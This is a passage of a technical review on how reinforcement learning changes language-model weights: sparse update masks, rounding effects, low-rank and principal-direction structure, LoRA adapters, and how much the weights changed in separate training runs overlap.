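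By a rough calculation, a thousand steps in the same direction at a learning rate of 0.000001, which Zhu and colleagues used, add up to 0.001. That is enough to change the stored value of any weight up to about 0.25, which includes nearly all of them. If each step went up or down at random, most of the movement would cancel out. The typical drift would be the learning rate times the square root of a thousand (about 32), enough to change the stored value only for weights smaller than about 0.008. The median weight in the models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured was larger, between 0.010 and 0.018.

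So a mask from a full run reflects both training and weight size. A large weight in the mask probably received fairly consistent updates, while a small one could be there through random drift. Random drift also slows as it accumulates, which may partly explain why Mukherjee and colleagues saw the share of unchanged weights level off.

Zhu and colleagues call the underlying tendency an optimization bias. In one run, the rows of an attention matrix with the highest share of changes at step 240 still had the highest share at step 1,200, although the total number of changes had grown. They attribute the bias to the pretrained model, partly because scrambling a layer's coordinates removes the overlap between runs.

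### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues propose that RL takes short steps, the structure of the pretrained model steers those steps away from its most influential directions, and rounding hides the smallest resulting changes. They call these stages gates. Hu and colleagues use the theory to explain their counts, and *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends it to distillation, in which one model learns from another.

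The first gate limits the length of a step. On-policy RL reweights answers that the model already gives, so its distribution of answers changes only slightly at each step. Suppose that the KL divergence between the model before and after a step is at most $K$. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\theta+\Delta}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F\Delta\le K
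\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\lVert\Delta\rVert_2\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}.$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly the model's probabilities respond to a small weight change in each direction. $\mu$ is a lower bound on that response over the directions the step can take. If $K$ becomes four times smaller, the maximum possible step length halves.

The limit still applies when developers remove the KL penalty, because clipping also restricts the change in probabilities. But the limit applies to each step separately, and Zhu and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the starting model rose steadily in a run without the penalty. The limit is also weak if some directions hardly affect the model's answers, because $\mu$ is then close to zero.

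The second gate concerns where the step goes. A classic result in matrix theory, Wedin's theorem, limits how far an update can rotate the space spanned by a matrix's top $k$ principal directions (its strongest singular vectors):

$$\sin\Theta_k\le\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}}.$$

Here $\Theta_k$ is the largest angle between the old and new spaces, $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2$ is the largest singular value of the update, and the denominator is the gap between the $k$th singular value of the starting matrix and the next one. If the gap is 1 and $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2$ is 0.05, the space rotates by less than 3 degrees. A companion result shows that no singular value can change by more than $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2$, which is 0.05 in this example.

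These results apply to any small update, including a random one, so they show that small steps preserve the main structure of a matrix, but not that RL avoids changing it. The argument that RL does avoid it is that a fixed limit on KL allows larger weight changes in directions that hardly affect the model's answers. How much RL uses that freedom depends on the gradients and the optimizer, so the claim needs evidence from trained models.

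Rounding is the third gate. Where RL concentrates its changes, they grow large enough to appear in the stored weights, and elsewhere rounding hides them. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe bf16 as amplifying the pattern rather than causing it.

### Whether RL avoids the principal weights

Measuring a large reasoning model's sensitivity in every direction would take too much computation, so Zhu and colleagues used what they called principal weights as a proxy. To find them, they rebuilt each starting matrix from its strongest SVD components and took the largest entries of the result. Earlier research had found that disturbing these weights sharply reduces a model's reasoning performance. If half of all weights are principal, about half of the changed weights should be principal by chance. Across the layers they examined, the changed weights included fewer principal weights than expected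 by chance and more very small weights. The overlap between changed and principal weights fell further when they excluded principal weights that were also small.

Rounding could produce all three results without any steering. An entry that is large in the rebuilt matrix also tends to be large in the original, and a large weight must move further before its stored value changes. Zhu and colleagues themselves attribute the preference for small weights to how easily small updates change them. To separate steering from rounding, researchers could compare principal weights with other weights of the same size, or check whether the 32-bit master weights show the same avoidance.

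Other measurements depend less on individual entries. RL barely rotated the principal directions and left the singular values almost the same, while SFT changed both much more. Zhu and colleagues found the same stability in agents trained to use tools and in models trained with DPO and SimPO. But by Wedin's theorem, smaller updates would have this effect whatever their direction. Scaling the SFT and RL updates to the same overall size would make the comparison more informative.

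*GCPO* (2026) found that updates over a whole run lie mostly outside the principal directions, but that individual steps sometimes overlap with them more than usual. Accuracy often declined gradually after these episodes. Deliberately increasing the overlap also lowered accuracy, and larger increases lowered it further. This suggests that RL can do harm by disturbing the principal directions, but it doesn't establish that the pretrained model is the reason RL updates normally lie outside them.

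### Training only selected weights

Zhu and colleagues also chose in advance which weights to train, but they built every mask from the starting model alone, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues needed a finished RL run. They started with a 1.5-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill and ran RL with the other weights in its matrices frozen. The scores are averages over four sets of mathematics problems.

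| Weights that could change | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Small | 58.6% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Small or non-principal | 74.0% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74.0% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training only the principal weights gave the lowest score both times, as the theory predicts. It also moved the model's answers away from the starting model's more slowly than full training did. Training only the small or non-principal weights came within a quarter of a point of full training after 500 steps, and its KL divergence stayed closest to that of full training.

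However, non-principal weights beat principal weights by only about 1.5 points. The small or non-principal set beats the random set by a similar amount after 500 steps, and nearly all of that margin comes from one 30-problem exam, AIME 2024. The table has no score for the starting model, so we can't tell what share of the improvement each set of weights recovered. Rounding could also contribute to the poor result for principal weights, because they tend to be large, so fewer of their changes would show up when the model runs. The experiment supports a mild preference for some weights over others, but it is far from showing that RL can work only through the preferred ones.

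### What the mask would describe

If this view is right, researchers could predict much of a mask before RL begins by sorting the starting weights by size. Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth update, roughly three-quarters of the changed positions in most matrices had also changed in an earlier update, and they describe these as a persistent "hot" set of weights. If the positions were random, the figure would be at most 6 percent, since each update changes about 0.6 percent of weights. But small weights can change at almost every step, so they would tend to form a hot set whatever the model was learning.

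An interpretability researcher would therefore need to compare the mask with random weights of the same sizes, since otherwise the mask could look special just because its weights are small. Overlap between runs needs the same control. If two masks overlap no more than the weights' starting sizes would predict, the overlap is evidence about the pretrained model, not about a shared circuit for the task.

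Large weights that changed may be more useful for studying the effects of the task, because random drift is less likely to have put them in the mask. The signs and sizes of the changes, which the mask leaves out, should provide even more information.

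## The case that the change is compact in directions rather than in individual weights

Singular value decomposition (SVD) uses the signs and sizes of the weight changes, which an update mask leaves out, so it can find a pattern spread across millions of weights.

To find out whether RL leaves such a pattern, researchers split each matrix's weight difference into its SVD components, keep the strongest $k$ and add them to the starting weights:

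$$W^{(k)}=W_0+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

They then measure how much of the trained model's performance the truncated model recovers. This grafts directions instead of individual weights. If a small $k$ is enough, the other components were unnecessary for that test.

### One component per matrix

Cai and colleagues recovered about 99 percent of the trained models' reasoning performance with one component per matrix ($k = 1$). The result was similar for a four-billion-weight Qwen model that learned a simplified form of poker by playing against itself. It won 62 percent of its test games with one component per matrix and 65 percent with the full update.

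However, scaling the component up to the norm of the whole update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) made it much stronger than it is in the trained models. In models trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the component had 19.3 percent of the update's norm on average, so scaling made it about five times stronger. Performance peaked at about 70 percent of the full norm, where the component was still more than three times as strong as in the trained models.

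The 99 percent figure is also a share of the trained model's accuracy, which includes whatever the starting model could already do. A Qwen model with eight billion weights solved 62.25 percent of 500 mathematics problems after a twentieth of its RL and 80.95 percent at the end, so by this measure the early checkpoint had recovered 77 percent of the final performance. A figure close to 100 percent still means that most of the gain was recovered, but middling figures are hard to interpret.

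Cai and colleagues ran the same test on other training methods, including distillation from a stronger model's answers and on-policy distillation, in which the model generates its own answers and the stronger model scores each token.

| Training method | Average norm of the update | Strongest component's share of the norm | Accuracy recovered with that component | Accuracy recovered with half of the components |
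|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 12.25% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.45% | 56.4% | 80.25% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.42% | 62.25% | 88.25% |
| DAPO | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% | 100% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that the effect is strongest in on-policy RL. But the recovered accuracy also rises steadily as the updates get smaller, and the SFT update is about a thousand times larger than the DAPO one. Scores of 1.5 and 2.5 percent are almost certainly worse than the starting models would get with no update. Putting the entire norm of a large update into one direction probably broke those models, so their scores are weak evidence about how many directions SFT needs. A fairer comparison would use SFT and RL updates of similar size.

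Components other than the strongest also work. When Cai and colleagues added them one at a time, performance fell gradually as the singular value decreased, and several of the stronger ones still produced much of the improvement. They take this to mean that the components all serve one "reasoning-enhancement pattern". It could also mean that the starting model was already close to the new behavior, so many different weight changes could produce it.

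Another experiment fits the second reading. Cai and colleagues took the first 20 tokens of each answer from the model with one component per matrix and had the starting model write the rest. This brought the starting model close to the fully trained model's performance. On one geometry problem, the starting model's own answer began "To solve this problem", while the trained model and the one-component model both began "Alright, I have this geometry problem in front of me". So much of the component's effect may come from changing the opening sentence, which sets the approach.

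The direction also seems to settle early in training. Cai and colleagues fitted a straight line to the strongest component's path over the first 40 percent of a DAPO run and used it to predict the final update. The predicted model averaged 53.3 percent on six tests, compared with 46.3 percent for the checkpoint at the 40 percent mark and 53.4 percent for the fully trained model. With GRPO, the prediction recovered about two-thirds of the remaining improvement.

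### A cleaner result in robot-control models

In *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) kept a few components without scaling them up, and also tried removing them. They studied models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. The models generate each movement by refining random noise over a handful of steps. Small parts of the network, called Timestep Modules, provide the rest with the current step.

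RL changed the Timestep Modules in few directions. Between 6 and 30 components accounted for 95 percent of the energy (the squared norm) of each matrix's update, compared with 250 to 650 after behavior cloning, the robot equivalent of SFT. But the RL updates to the attention and feed-forward parts had a high rank.

Oh and colleagues then reset parts of the trained models to their starting values. Averaged over six comparisons, the models succeeded at 60.8 percent of tasks before RL and 86.3 percent after it. They succeeded at 80.9 percent when they kept only the Timestep Module changes, and at 66.6 percent when they kept only the attention and feed-forward changes. GR00T N1.5 was an exception, falling from 90.3 to 61.3 percent when it kept only the Timestep Module changes.

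The most informative test separated the four strongest components of each matrix in the Timestep Module updates from the rest. On one set of tasks, a model succeeded 42.8 percent of the time before RL and 69.6 percent with the full Timestep Module updates. With only the four strongest components of each matrix, it succeeded 66.6 percent of the time, and with only the remaining components, 22.6 percent. Removing the four strongest components left the model worse than before RL on five of six benchmarks, so the weaker components did harm when applied without the strong ones.

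This is good evidence that a few directions can carry most of an update's effect, but the updates have a low rank for a reason that does not apply to language models. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, one for each input, so its rank can't exceed the number of different inputs. The Timestep Modules receive only the step number, so if a robot uses five steps, they receive only five different inputs during RL, whatever the camera shows. Behavior cloning normally trains on a continuous range of steps, but when Oh and colleagues restricted it to the same few steps as RL, its updates also had a low rank. A language model's matrices receive a different input for almost every token, so the number of inputs does not force their updates to have a low rank.

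### How a full-rank update can depend on one direction

One component can be enough even though Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL updates have nearly full rank. Rank counts weak and strong components equally, and energy measures each component's share of the update's size. Neither measures the effect on behavior, which has to be tested by running the truncated model.

In the DAPO models, the strongest component has 19.3 percent of the update's norm but only about 3.7 percent of its energy (the squared norm). The other 96 percent is spread over thousands of weaker components, yet the model scored just as well without them once the strongest one was scaled up. Random changes would also produce a strongest component, but in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix it would have only about 3 percent of the norm. So these updates have a dominant direction that chance doesn't explain, although most of their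 energy is spread across other directions.

Rounding probably accounts for some of the diffuse part of the change, since it can give even a rank-one update a high rank. Oh and colleagues attribute high-rank noise in their GR00T models to low-precision training. On one set of tasks, keeping only the four strongest components gave a success rate of 81.2 percent, compared with 81.6 percent with the noise included.

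A component with little energy can have a large effect if the model's activations often point along its input direction. It then pushes the output the same way at many tokens, while the diffuse changes push in many unrelated directions and partly cancel out. But the need to scale up the strongest component suggests that the rest of the update is also useful. Energy is also a poor guide to behavior across training methods. The strongest component had a similar share of the norm in distillation and DPO, but it recovered 1.5 percent of the accuracy in one and 62.25 percent in the other.

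### Spectral rewiring

Zhang and colleagues describe the update in terms of the directions that the starting model already uses. If the SVD of a starting matrix is $W_0=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, they calculate

$$M=U^{\top}\Delta W\,V,\qquad \Delta W^{*}=UMV^{\top},$$

and add $\Delta W^{*}$ to the starting weights in place of the full update. They call $M$ the rewiring matrix. In the starting model, each input direction feeds only its own output direction, with a strength given by $\Sigma$. The diagonal entries of $M$ make these existing links stronger or weaker. An entry off the diagonal, $M_{ij}$, makes output direction $i$ respond to input direction $j$ as well.

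Zhang and colleagues interpret the directions as "atomic skills" that RL connects in new ways. In their hypothetical example, a model detects a triangle's side lengths along one direction and an angle along another, and learns to send both to a third direction that represents the area formula. They did not identify these directions in a real model. A matrix full of off-diagonal entries also doesn't prove that RL has combined skills, since almost any update would produce one in these coordinates.

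Before projecting the update, they reduced it to the smallest number of its strongest components that kept each model's score on the AIME mathematics exams close to the fully trained model's. The scores below are averages over 32 attempts at the 2024 exam, and the last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Share of components kept | Before RL | After RL | With the reduced update | Gain recovered, 2024 exam | Gain recovered, 2025 exam |
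|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 1% | 31.7% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 99% | 89% |
| POLARIS 4B | 10% | 72.5% | 78.8% | 78.0% | 88% | 75% |
| OLMo-3.1-Think 32B | 1% | 74.5% | 79.6% | 78.9% | 87% | 87% |
| OLMo-3.1-RL-Zero 7B | 30% | 22.1% | 50.2% | 49.0% | 96% | 98% |

The paper's claim that the method preserves over 99 percent of performance again includes what the models could do before RL. The method preserves 75 to 99 percent of the improvement from RL. That is still a large effect for a small update, since the rewiring matrices amount to 0.58 percent of the model's parameters for DeepScaleR and 7.75 percent for POLARIS.

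For interpretability, the number of directions matters more than the storage. One percent is about 15 components in each large matrix of DeepScaleR, or more than 2,000 in the whole model. The 7B model, which went straight from pretraining to RL, needed about 1,200 components in a 4,096-wide matrix. Zhang and colleagues also found that the method fell short after very long training. JustRL, which had more than 4,000 steps of RL, scored about 43 percent on AIME 2024 with the method and about 52 percent with the full update. The method also worked less well when a model learned to code through RL without earlier SFT on code. They suggest that in such cases RL teaches the model something new instead of reorganizing what it already has.

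Projection onto the starting model's directions barely changed average accuracy. On the 2025 exam, the 32B model scored 75.5 percent with the strongest 1 percent of components and no projection, 75.2 percent with projection, and 75.8 percent with the full update. When one correct answer in 32 attempts was enough, the model solved 28 of the 30 problems with projection and 26 without it. This two-problem difference is weak evidence that the pretrained directions have a special role.

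A test on DeepScaleR gives somewhat stronger evidence that the pretrained directions matter. Replacing them with random ones lowered the score from 40.2 to 36.7 percent. Keeping only the off-diagonal entries of $M$ gave 38.5 percent, while keeping only the diagonal gave 30.7 percent, slightly below the starting model. The diagonal contains less than 0.1 percent of the entries in this 1,536 by 1,536 matrix, which makes the last result less striking.

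### Whether this contradicts the avoidance of principal directions

Zhu and colleagues found that RL mostly avoids the starting matrix's principal directions, while Zhang and colleagues located the useful part of the update inside its "spectral subspace". Whether these findings conflict depends on how many singular vectors $U$ and $V$ contain. The main text of the rewiring paper uses all of them, but its step-by-step algorithm uses only the strongest $k$.

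If $U$ and $V$ contain all the singular vectors, the subspace includes the weakest directions as well as the principal ones. For a square matrix, these vectors cover every possible direction, so the projection removes nothing and $\Delta W^{*}$ is the same as $\Delta W$. For a rectangular matrix, the projection removes only changes along directions on the longer side that the starting matrix never used. An update could therefore avoid the principal directions completely and still pass through this projection.

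If $U$ and $V$ contain only the strongest 1 percent of directions, there is a real conflict, because an update that avoided those directions would mostly disappear. The published sizes are evidence against this reading. In DeepScaleR, $M$ would then be about 15 by 15 for each of 196 matrices, or about 44,000 numbers in total, but Zhang and colleagues report nine million.

The two findings are therefore probably compatible, though the inconsistent description leaves some doubt. They agree that the diagonal entries of $M$ are small, which for a small update follows from Zhu and colleagues' finding that RL hardly changes the singular values. Zhang and colleagues could settle the remaining doubt by reporting how much of $M$'s energy involves the strongest singular vectors, which should be very little if Zhu and colleagues are right.

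### Training in only a few directions

Researchers can also limit the number of directions before training begins. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the starting matrix and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is the update:

$$\Delta W=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

$A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns, so the update has rank at most $r$. The factor $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. Together, $A$ and $B$ are called an adapter. *Tina* (2025) describes a family of 1.5-billion-weight reasoning models trained this way with a GRPO-style algorithm. A developer can switch the trained behavior on or off by attaching or removing the adapter.

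Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, used adapters of rank 16 to compare how SFT and GRPO distribute an update over the available directions. They trained eight Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems at four learning rates and tracked the effective rank,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is component $i$'s share of the energy. Two equally strong components give an effective rank of 2. If one has 90 percent of the energy and the other 10 percent, the effective rank is about 1.4.

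Under GRPO, the effective rank fell during training at every learning rate. Under SFT, it rose after about 25 steps at the middle learning rates, which worked best for models that benefited from SFT. To find the cause, Liu and colleagues converted SFT into GRPO one change at a time. Replacing the given answers with correct answers from the model made little difference. The pattern switched to GRPO's when they subtracted the average reward of each group of answers, as GRPO does when it calculates advantages. Moving to full GRPO, with fresh answers at each stage, changed little more.

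Subtracting the average cancels the parts of the gradients that right and wrong answers to a prompt share. In a simplified mathematical model, Liu and colleagues show that this weakens the random part of the gradient that would otherwise spread the update over more directions. If the same holds for ordinary RL, the concentration comes from a detail of the algorithm rather than mainly from training on the model's own fresh answers, as Cai and colleagues propose. But an adapter with only 16 directions may behave differently from a full matrix.

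Liu and colleagues also found that, at low learning rates, the space spanned by the 16 directions rotated faster under GRPO than under SFT. This is surprising given how steadily the strongest direction moved in the experiments by Cai and colleagues. Both findings can be true because the measure of rotation counts the weakest of the 16 directions as much as the strongest.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, using a method called TinyLoRA. They used RL to train only 13 parameters (26 bytes) in a Qwen2.5 model with about eight billion weights, and the model scored 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. On harder tests, they report recovering 90 percent of the improvement while training a thousandth as many parameters. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

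Thirteen numbers are too few to specify even one new direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, so nearly everything about the possible updates must be fixed in advance. The ability to solve the problems must have come almost entirely from the starting model. As with training a random 1 percent of the weights, success in a tiny set of directions does not mean that ordinary RL would use those directions.

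### Reading the directions

A rank-one update is easier to inspect than a mask because it changes a layer's output in only one way:

$$y=W_0x+b\,(a\cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the input and $a$ and $b$ are vectors. A researcher can record the single number $a\cdot x$ at every token and look for what the highest values have in common.

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-one adapter for each of the seven attention and feed-forward matrices in each of the 64 layers of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. Each adapter produces one number per token, for a total of 448. However, they trained the adapters with supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, so their results are not direct evidence about what reinforcement learning does to a model.

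The adapters had less than 0.03 percent as many trainable parameters as the model. On AIME 2024, they raised the score from 23.3 to 50 percent, while SFT on all the weights raised it to 60 percent, so the adapters recovered 73 percent of the gain from full SFT. They recovered 86 percent of the gain on a broader set of mathematics problems and 90 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions.

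These results weaken the claim that compact updates are specific to RL. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, one component from a finished SFT update recovered almost nothing. Ward and colleagues restricted SFT to one component per matrix from the start, and this worked well. Cutting down a finished update shows how that training run happened to distribute its changes, but not how few directions the task needs.

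Some of the 448 numbers had clear meanings. One was consistently high at the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before rechecking a step. Another responded to single-letter variables and exponents, and a third to position numbers in the names of molecules. The adapter directions responded more often than ordinary neurons in the starting model to mathematical symbols, answers and phrases that steer the reasoning.

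Most of the directions were harder to label. Ward and colleagues had another language model examine the 64 strongest examples for each one, and the model judged only 22 percent of the directions to have a single clear meaning, about the same as for ordinary neurons. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds the 448 numbers from a few entries in a longer list of features. Of the roughly 2,000 features it found, 62 percent had a clear meaning. The higher percentage suggests that even rank-one updates often mix several concepts in one direction. Both percentages depend on a language model's judgment, and Ward and colleagues warn that it may miss a feature's true role.

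The researchers had mixed results when they tested what the directions do. Removing all the feed-forward adapters hurt performance badly, and on one of the three tests the model did worse than the starting model. Removing all the attention adapters did less harm. But when the researchers pushed the model's activations along individual directions, they saw little effect until the push was more than 50 times the normal strength, at which point the model tended to write "Wait" and backtrack. They call these experiments inconclusive, so the labels are a better guide to when a direction is active than to what it causes.

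Oh and colleagues had more success in changing behavior with directions that came from RL. The Timestep Modules produce a "shift vector", which the network adds to its activations, and RL changed this vector in a distinctive direction at each layer and step. How far a robot model's activations lay along these directions often predicted success well, even on tasks left out when fitting the predictor. A successful attempt scored higher than a failed one 99.6 percent of the time on one benchmark, but only 74.2 percent of the time on another. Pushing the activations toward the values typical of successful attempts raised the trained models' success rates by 2 to 4 percentage points, while random pushes of the same size did not help. However, "success" is a very broad label, and it doesn't specify what the model does differently when an attempt succeeds.

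## Do separate training runs change the same weights?

If RL works by adjusting one particular mechanism in the starting model, separate runs should adjust the same mechanism, and researchers could focus on the part of the weight difference that the runs share. But runs can agree in several ways. They can change the same weights, and they can increase or decrease the same ones. Their updates can point in the same overall direction, which also depends on the size of each change. The trained models can also behave the same way even if their weights changed differently.

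Two runs can change the same positions in opposite ways. They can also produce the same function without changing any of the same positions. Suppose a layer calculates $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and its two inputs are always equal. If one run adds 0.02 to $w_1$ and another adds 0.02 to $w_2$, the two models give identical outputs.

### Overlap in positions

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of weights that changed in both runs divided by the number that changed in at least one:

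$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of changed weights. The index is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Random sets also overlap. If one run changes a share $p$ of the weights at random and the other a share $q$, the expected value is about

$$\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}.$$

The index expected by chance is 0.33 for two runs that each change half of the weights and 0.82 for two that each change 90 percent, so a high index is hard to interpret without the chance level.

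Mukherjee and colleagues trained an eight-billion-weight Tulu model twice with different random seeds. Each run changed 36.7 percent of the weights, and 60.5 percent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other. The Jaccard index was about 0.43, compared with 0.22 expected by chance. Both runs used DPO on a fixed set of answers, so changing the seed probably did little more than reorder the data. In online RL, a new seed also changes the answers the model writes and learns from, so the changed weights might overlap less.

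They also trained on pairs of right and wrong answers to mathematics problems instead of Tulu's general preference data. The mathematics run changed only 14.6 percent of the weights. Of those, 67.1 percent also changed in the run on Tulu's data, slightly more than the 60.5 percent for a new seed. The overlap expected by chance is 36.7 percent in both cases. If the overlapping weights formed a circuit for a particular task, changing the task should have reduced the overlap.

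In a further comparison, which used a different starting model, they changed the seed, the data and the algorithm together. Of the weights that changed with DPO, 59.1 percent also changed with PRIME, compared with the 23 percent expected by chance.

Zhu and colleagues compared five public models trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill. In the layer they give figures for, the average Jaccard index between the sets of weights changed in different runs was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. A typical index of 0.58 means that about 73 percent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in another, while the typical chance level of 0.43 corresponds to 60 percent. Four of the five runs used GRPO and two came from the same project, ProRL, although Zhu and colleagues describe the runs as using disjoint data and RL variants.

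*Sparsity Curse* gives enough information to calculate the overlap for two more pairs of public models. Only the table's figures from Zhu and colleagues are published Jaccard values; the rest are calculated from the published shares of changed weights.

| Source | Models compared | What differed | Jaccard index | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Two 8B models | Seed | 0.43 | 0.22 |
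| Mukherjee and colleagues | Two 8B models | Data | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Two 7B models | Seed, data and algorithm | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Five 1.5B models | Data and some algorithms | 0.55–0.60 | 0.37–0.47 |
| *Sparsity Curse* | Two 7B mathematics models | Separate projects | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| *Sparsity Curse* | 1.5B mathematics and code models | Task | 0.54 | 0.15 |

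The overlap is well above chance in every comparison. Zhu and colleagues mapped how many of the five runs had changed each weight and saw stripes. The stripes ran along the rows of the query, key and value matrices, which produce the numbers that an attention head works with, and along the columns of the output matrix, which takes the head's result as input. Zhu and colleagues found similar stripes in Llama and Mistral models.

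Finding that two runs changed a similar number of weights is much weaker evidence than finding that they changed weights in the same positions. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) studied mid-training, an extra stage of training on mathematics, code and science between pretraining and RL. It states that RL applies identical weight changes whether or not a model has had this stage, but it measured only how much each part of the model changed. In an eight-billion-weight Granite model, for example, RL noticeably changed 5.7 percent of the value weights with mid-training and 7.5 percent without it, and these could be different weights. After RL, the Granite model with mid-training scored about 40 percent on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, while the one without it scored near zero on the AIME exams.

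### A baseline that accounts for weight size

Both Mukherjee and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues calculate the overlap expected by chance as if every weight in a matrix were equally likely to change. But the stored values of small weights change more easily, so two runs can change many of the same weights without having learned anything in common.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $p_i$ be the probability that weight $i$ changes in a run, and suppose that two runs are otherwise independent. The expected share of one run's changed weights that also change in the other is

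$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p_i]}=\bar p+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{\bar p},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average probability. The uniform baseline is $\bar p$ alone. Any lasting difference between weights adds to it, whether that difference is in their size or in how consistently the task pushes them.

Suppose, using invented probabilities, that 30 percent of the weights are small and change in 80 percent of runs, while the rest are large and change in 18 percent of runs. Each run would change 36.6 percent of the weights, and two unrelated runs would share about 59 percent of their changed weights, with a Jaccard index of about 0.42. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar overlap between runs with different seeds, at 60.5 percent and 0.43.

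A better baseline would match weights by size. Researchers could sort the weights of each matrix into narrow groups by their starting magnitude and record the share that changed in each group. With $n_b$ weights in group $b$, of which the runs change shares $p_b$ and $q_b$, the expected number in common is

$$\sum_b n_b\,p_b\,q_b.$$

Overlap beyond this number would need an explanation other than size. The calculation requires no new training, only the weights before and after RL.

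We can only infer how much of the reported overlap would remain under this control. Zhu and colleagues found that the changed weights include more small ones than chance would predict, so the uniform baseline probably makes the agreement look stronger than it is. Weight size could also explain why changing the data did not reduce the overlap. The mathematics run changed fewer weights, and if those were mostly the easiest ones to change, they would be especially likely to change in the other run too. Weight size could also account for the stripes if some rows and columns contain unusually small weights.

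### Scrambling a layer without changing what it does

Zhu and colleagues tested the role of the pretrained weights by rearranging them. Inside an attention head, the value matrix $V$ produces a list of numbers and the output matrix $O$ reads it. If $R$ is a rotation, then $RR^{\top}$ is the identity matrix, so

$$(VR)(R^{\top}O)=VO.$$

Rotating one matrix and undoing the rotation in the other changes nearly every weight but not the layer's output. They also shuffled the order of the attention heads and changed all four attention matrices to match, which doesn't affect the output either.

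They applied both changes to layer 20 of a four-billion-weight Qwen model and only the rotation to layer 25. They then ran RL and compared the positions of the weights that RL changed with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to about chance in these two layers but stayed high in the unmodified layers. They call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained model's geometry is the source of the bias.

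Neither the main text nor the appendix describes converting the shuffled model's mask back to the original coordinates. Without that step, shuffling would lower the overlap even if RL changed the same parts of the model. For example, if RL mainly changes head 3 and the shuffle moves that head to position 7, RL will then mainly change position 7, and the masks will no longer match. With the conversion, shuffling should make almost no difference to the overlap, because Adam applies the same rule to a weight wherever it is in the matrix.

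Individual weights can't be converted this way after a rotation, because each new weight is a mixture of many old ones. Researchers could rotate the whole weight difference back, but almost every entry would then be nonzero, so they would have to compare directions instead of masks.

The test rules out the explanation that the architecture or training software favours certain positions regardless of the numbers stored there, because the overlap would then have survived the scrambling. The overlap must therefore depend on how the pretrained weights are arranged. But a rotation leaves a matrix's singular values unchanged and only expresses its principal directions in new coordinates, so it preserves the geometry in the three-gate theory. It does change which individual weights are large and which are small, so the overlap would also be expected to fall if weight size determined the mask.

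### Signs and directions

Comparing the signs of the changes is less sensitive to weight size. A small weight may be likely to change in every run, but its size doesn't make two runs more likely to move it in the same direction. If two runs are unrelated, the signs should match for about half of the weights that both runs change.

*Sparsity Curse* reports figures for the two 7B mathematics models in the table. Training changed 14.3 percent of the weights in one model and 23.3 percent in the other. The same 11.5 percent changed in both, so about 81 percent of the weights that changed in the first model also changed in the second. But 49 percent of these shared weights, or 5.6 percent of all weights, moved in opposite directions, about as many as chance would produce. Drift in small weights would produce this pattern, but repeated strengthening of a single circuit would not.

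Other pairs agree much more. The 1.5B mathematics and code models in the table, DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, moved only about 10 percent of their shared weights in opposite directions. The same team developed both, so a common stage of training could explain the agreement, although *Sparsity Curse* lists them as separate runs from the same starting model. DeepScaleR and another mathematics model, E1-Math, moved only 0.56 percent of all weights in opposite directions, while each conflicted with a third model on more than 6 percent. If the runs were really independent, agreement across different tasks on the direction of change would be more interesting than overlap in which weights changed.

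Cosine similarity also takes account of the size of each change:

$$\cos(\Delta W_A,\Delta W_B)=\frac{\sum_{ij}(\Delta W_A)_{ij}(\Delta W_B)_{ij}}{\lVert\Delta W_A\rVert_F\,\lVert\Delta W_B\rVert_F}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two updates, and the denominator is the product of their norms. The ratio is 1 when the updates point in the same direction, −1 when they point in opposite directions, and about 0 when their directions are unrelated. The near-orthogonal updates in *Sparsity Curse* come from the 7B pair and a pair of 1.5B mathematics models.

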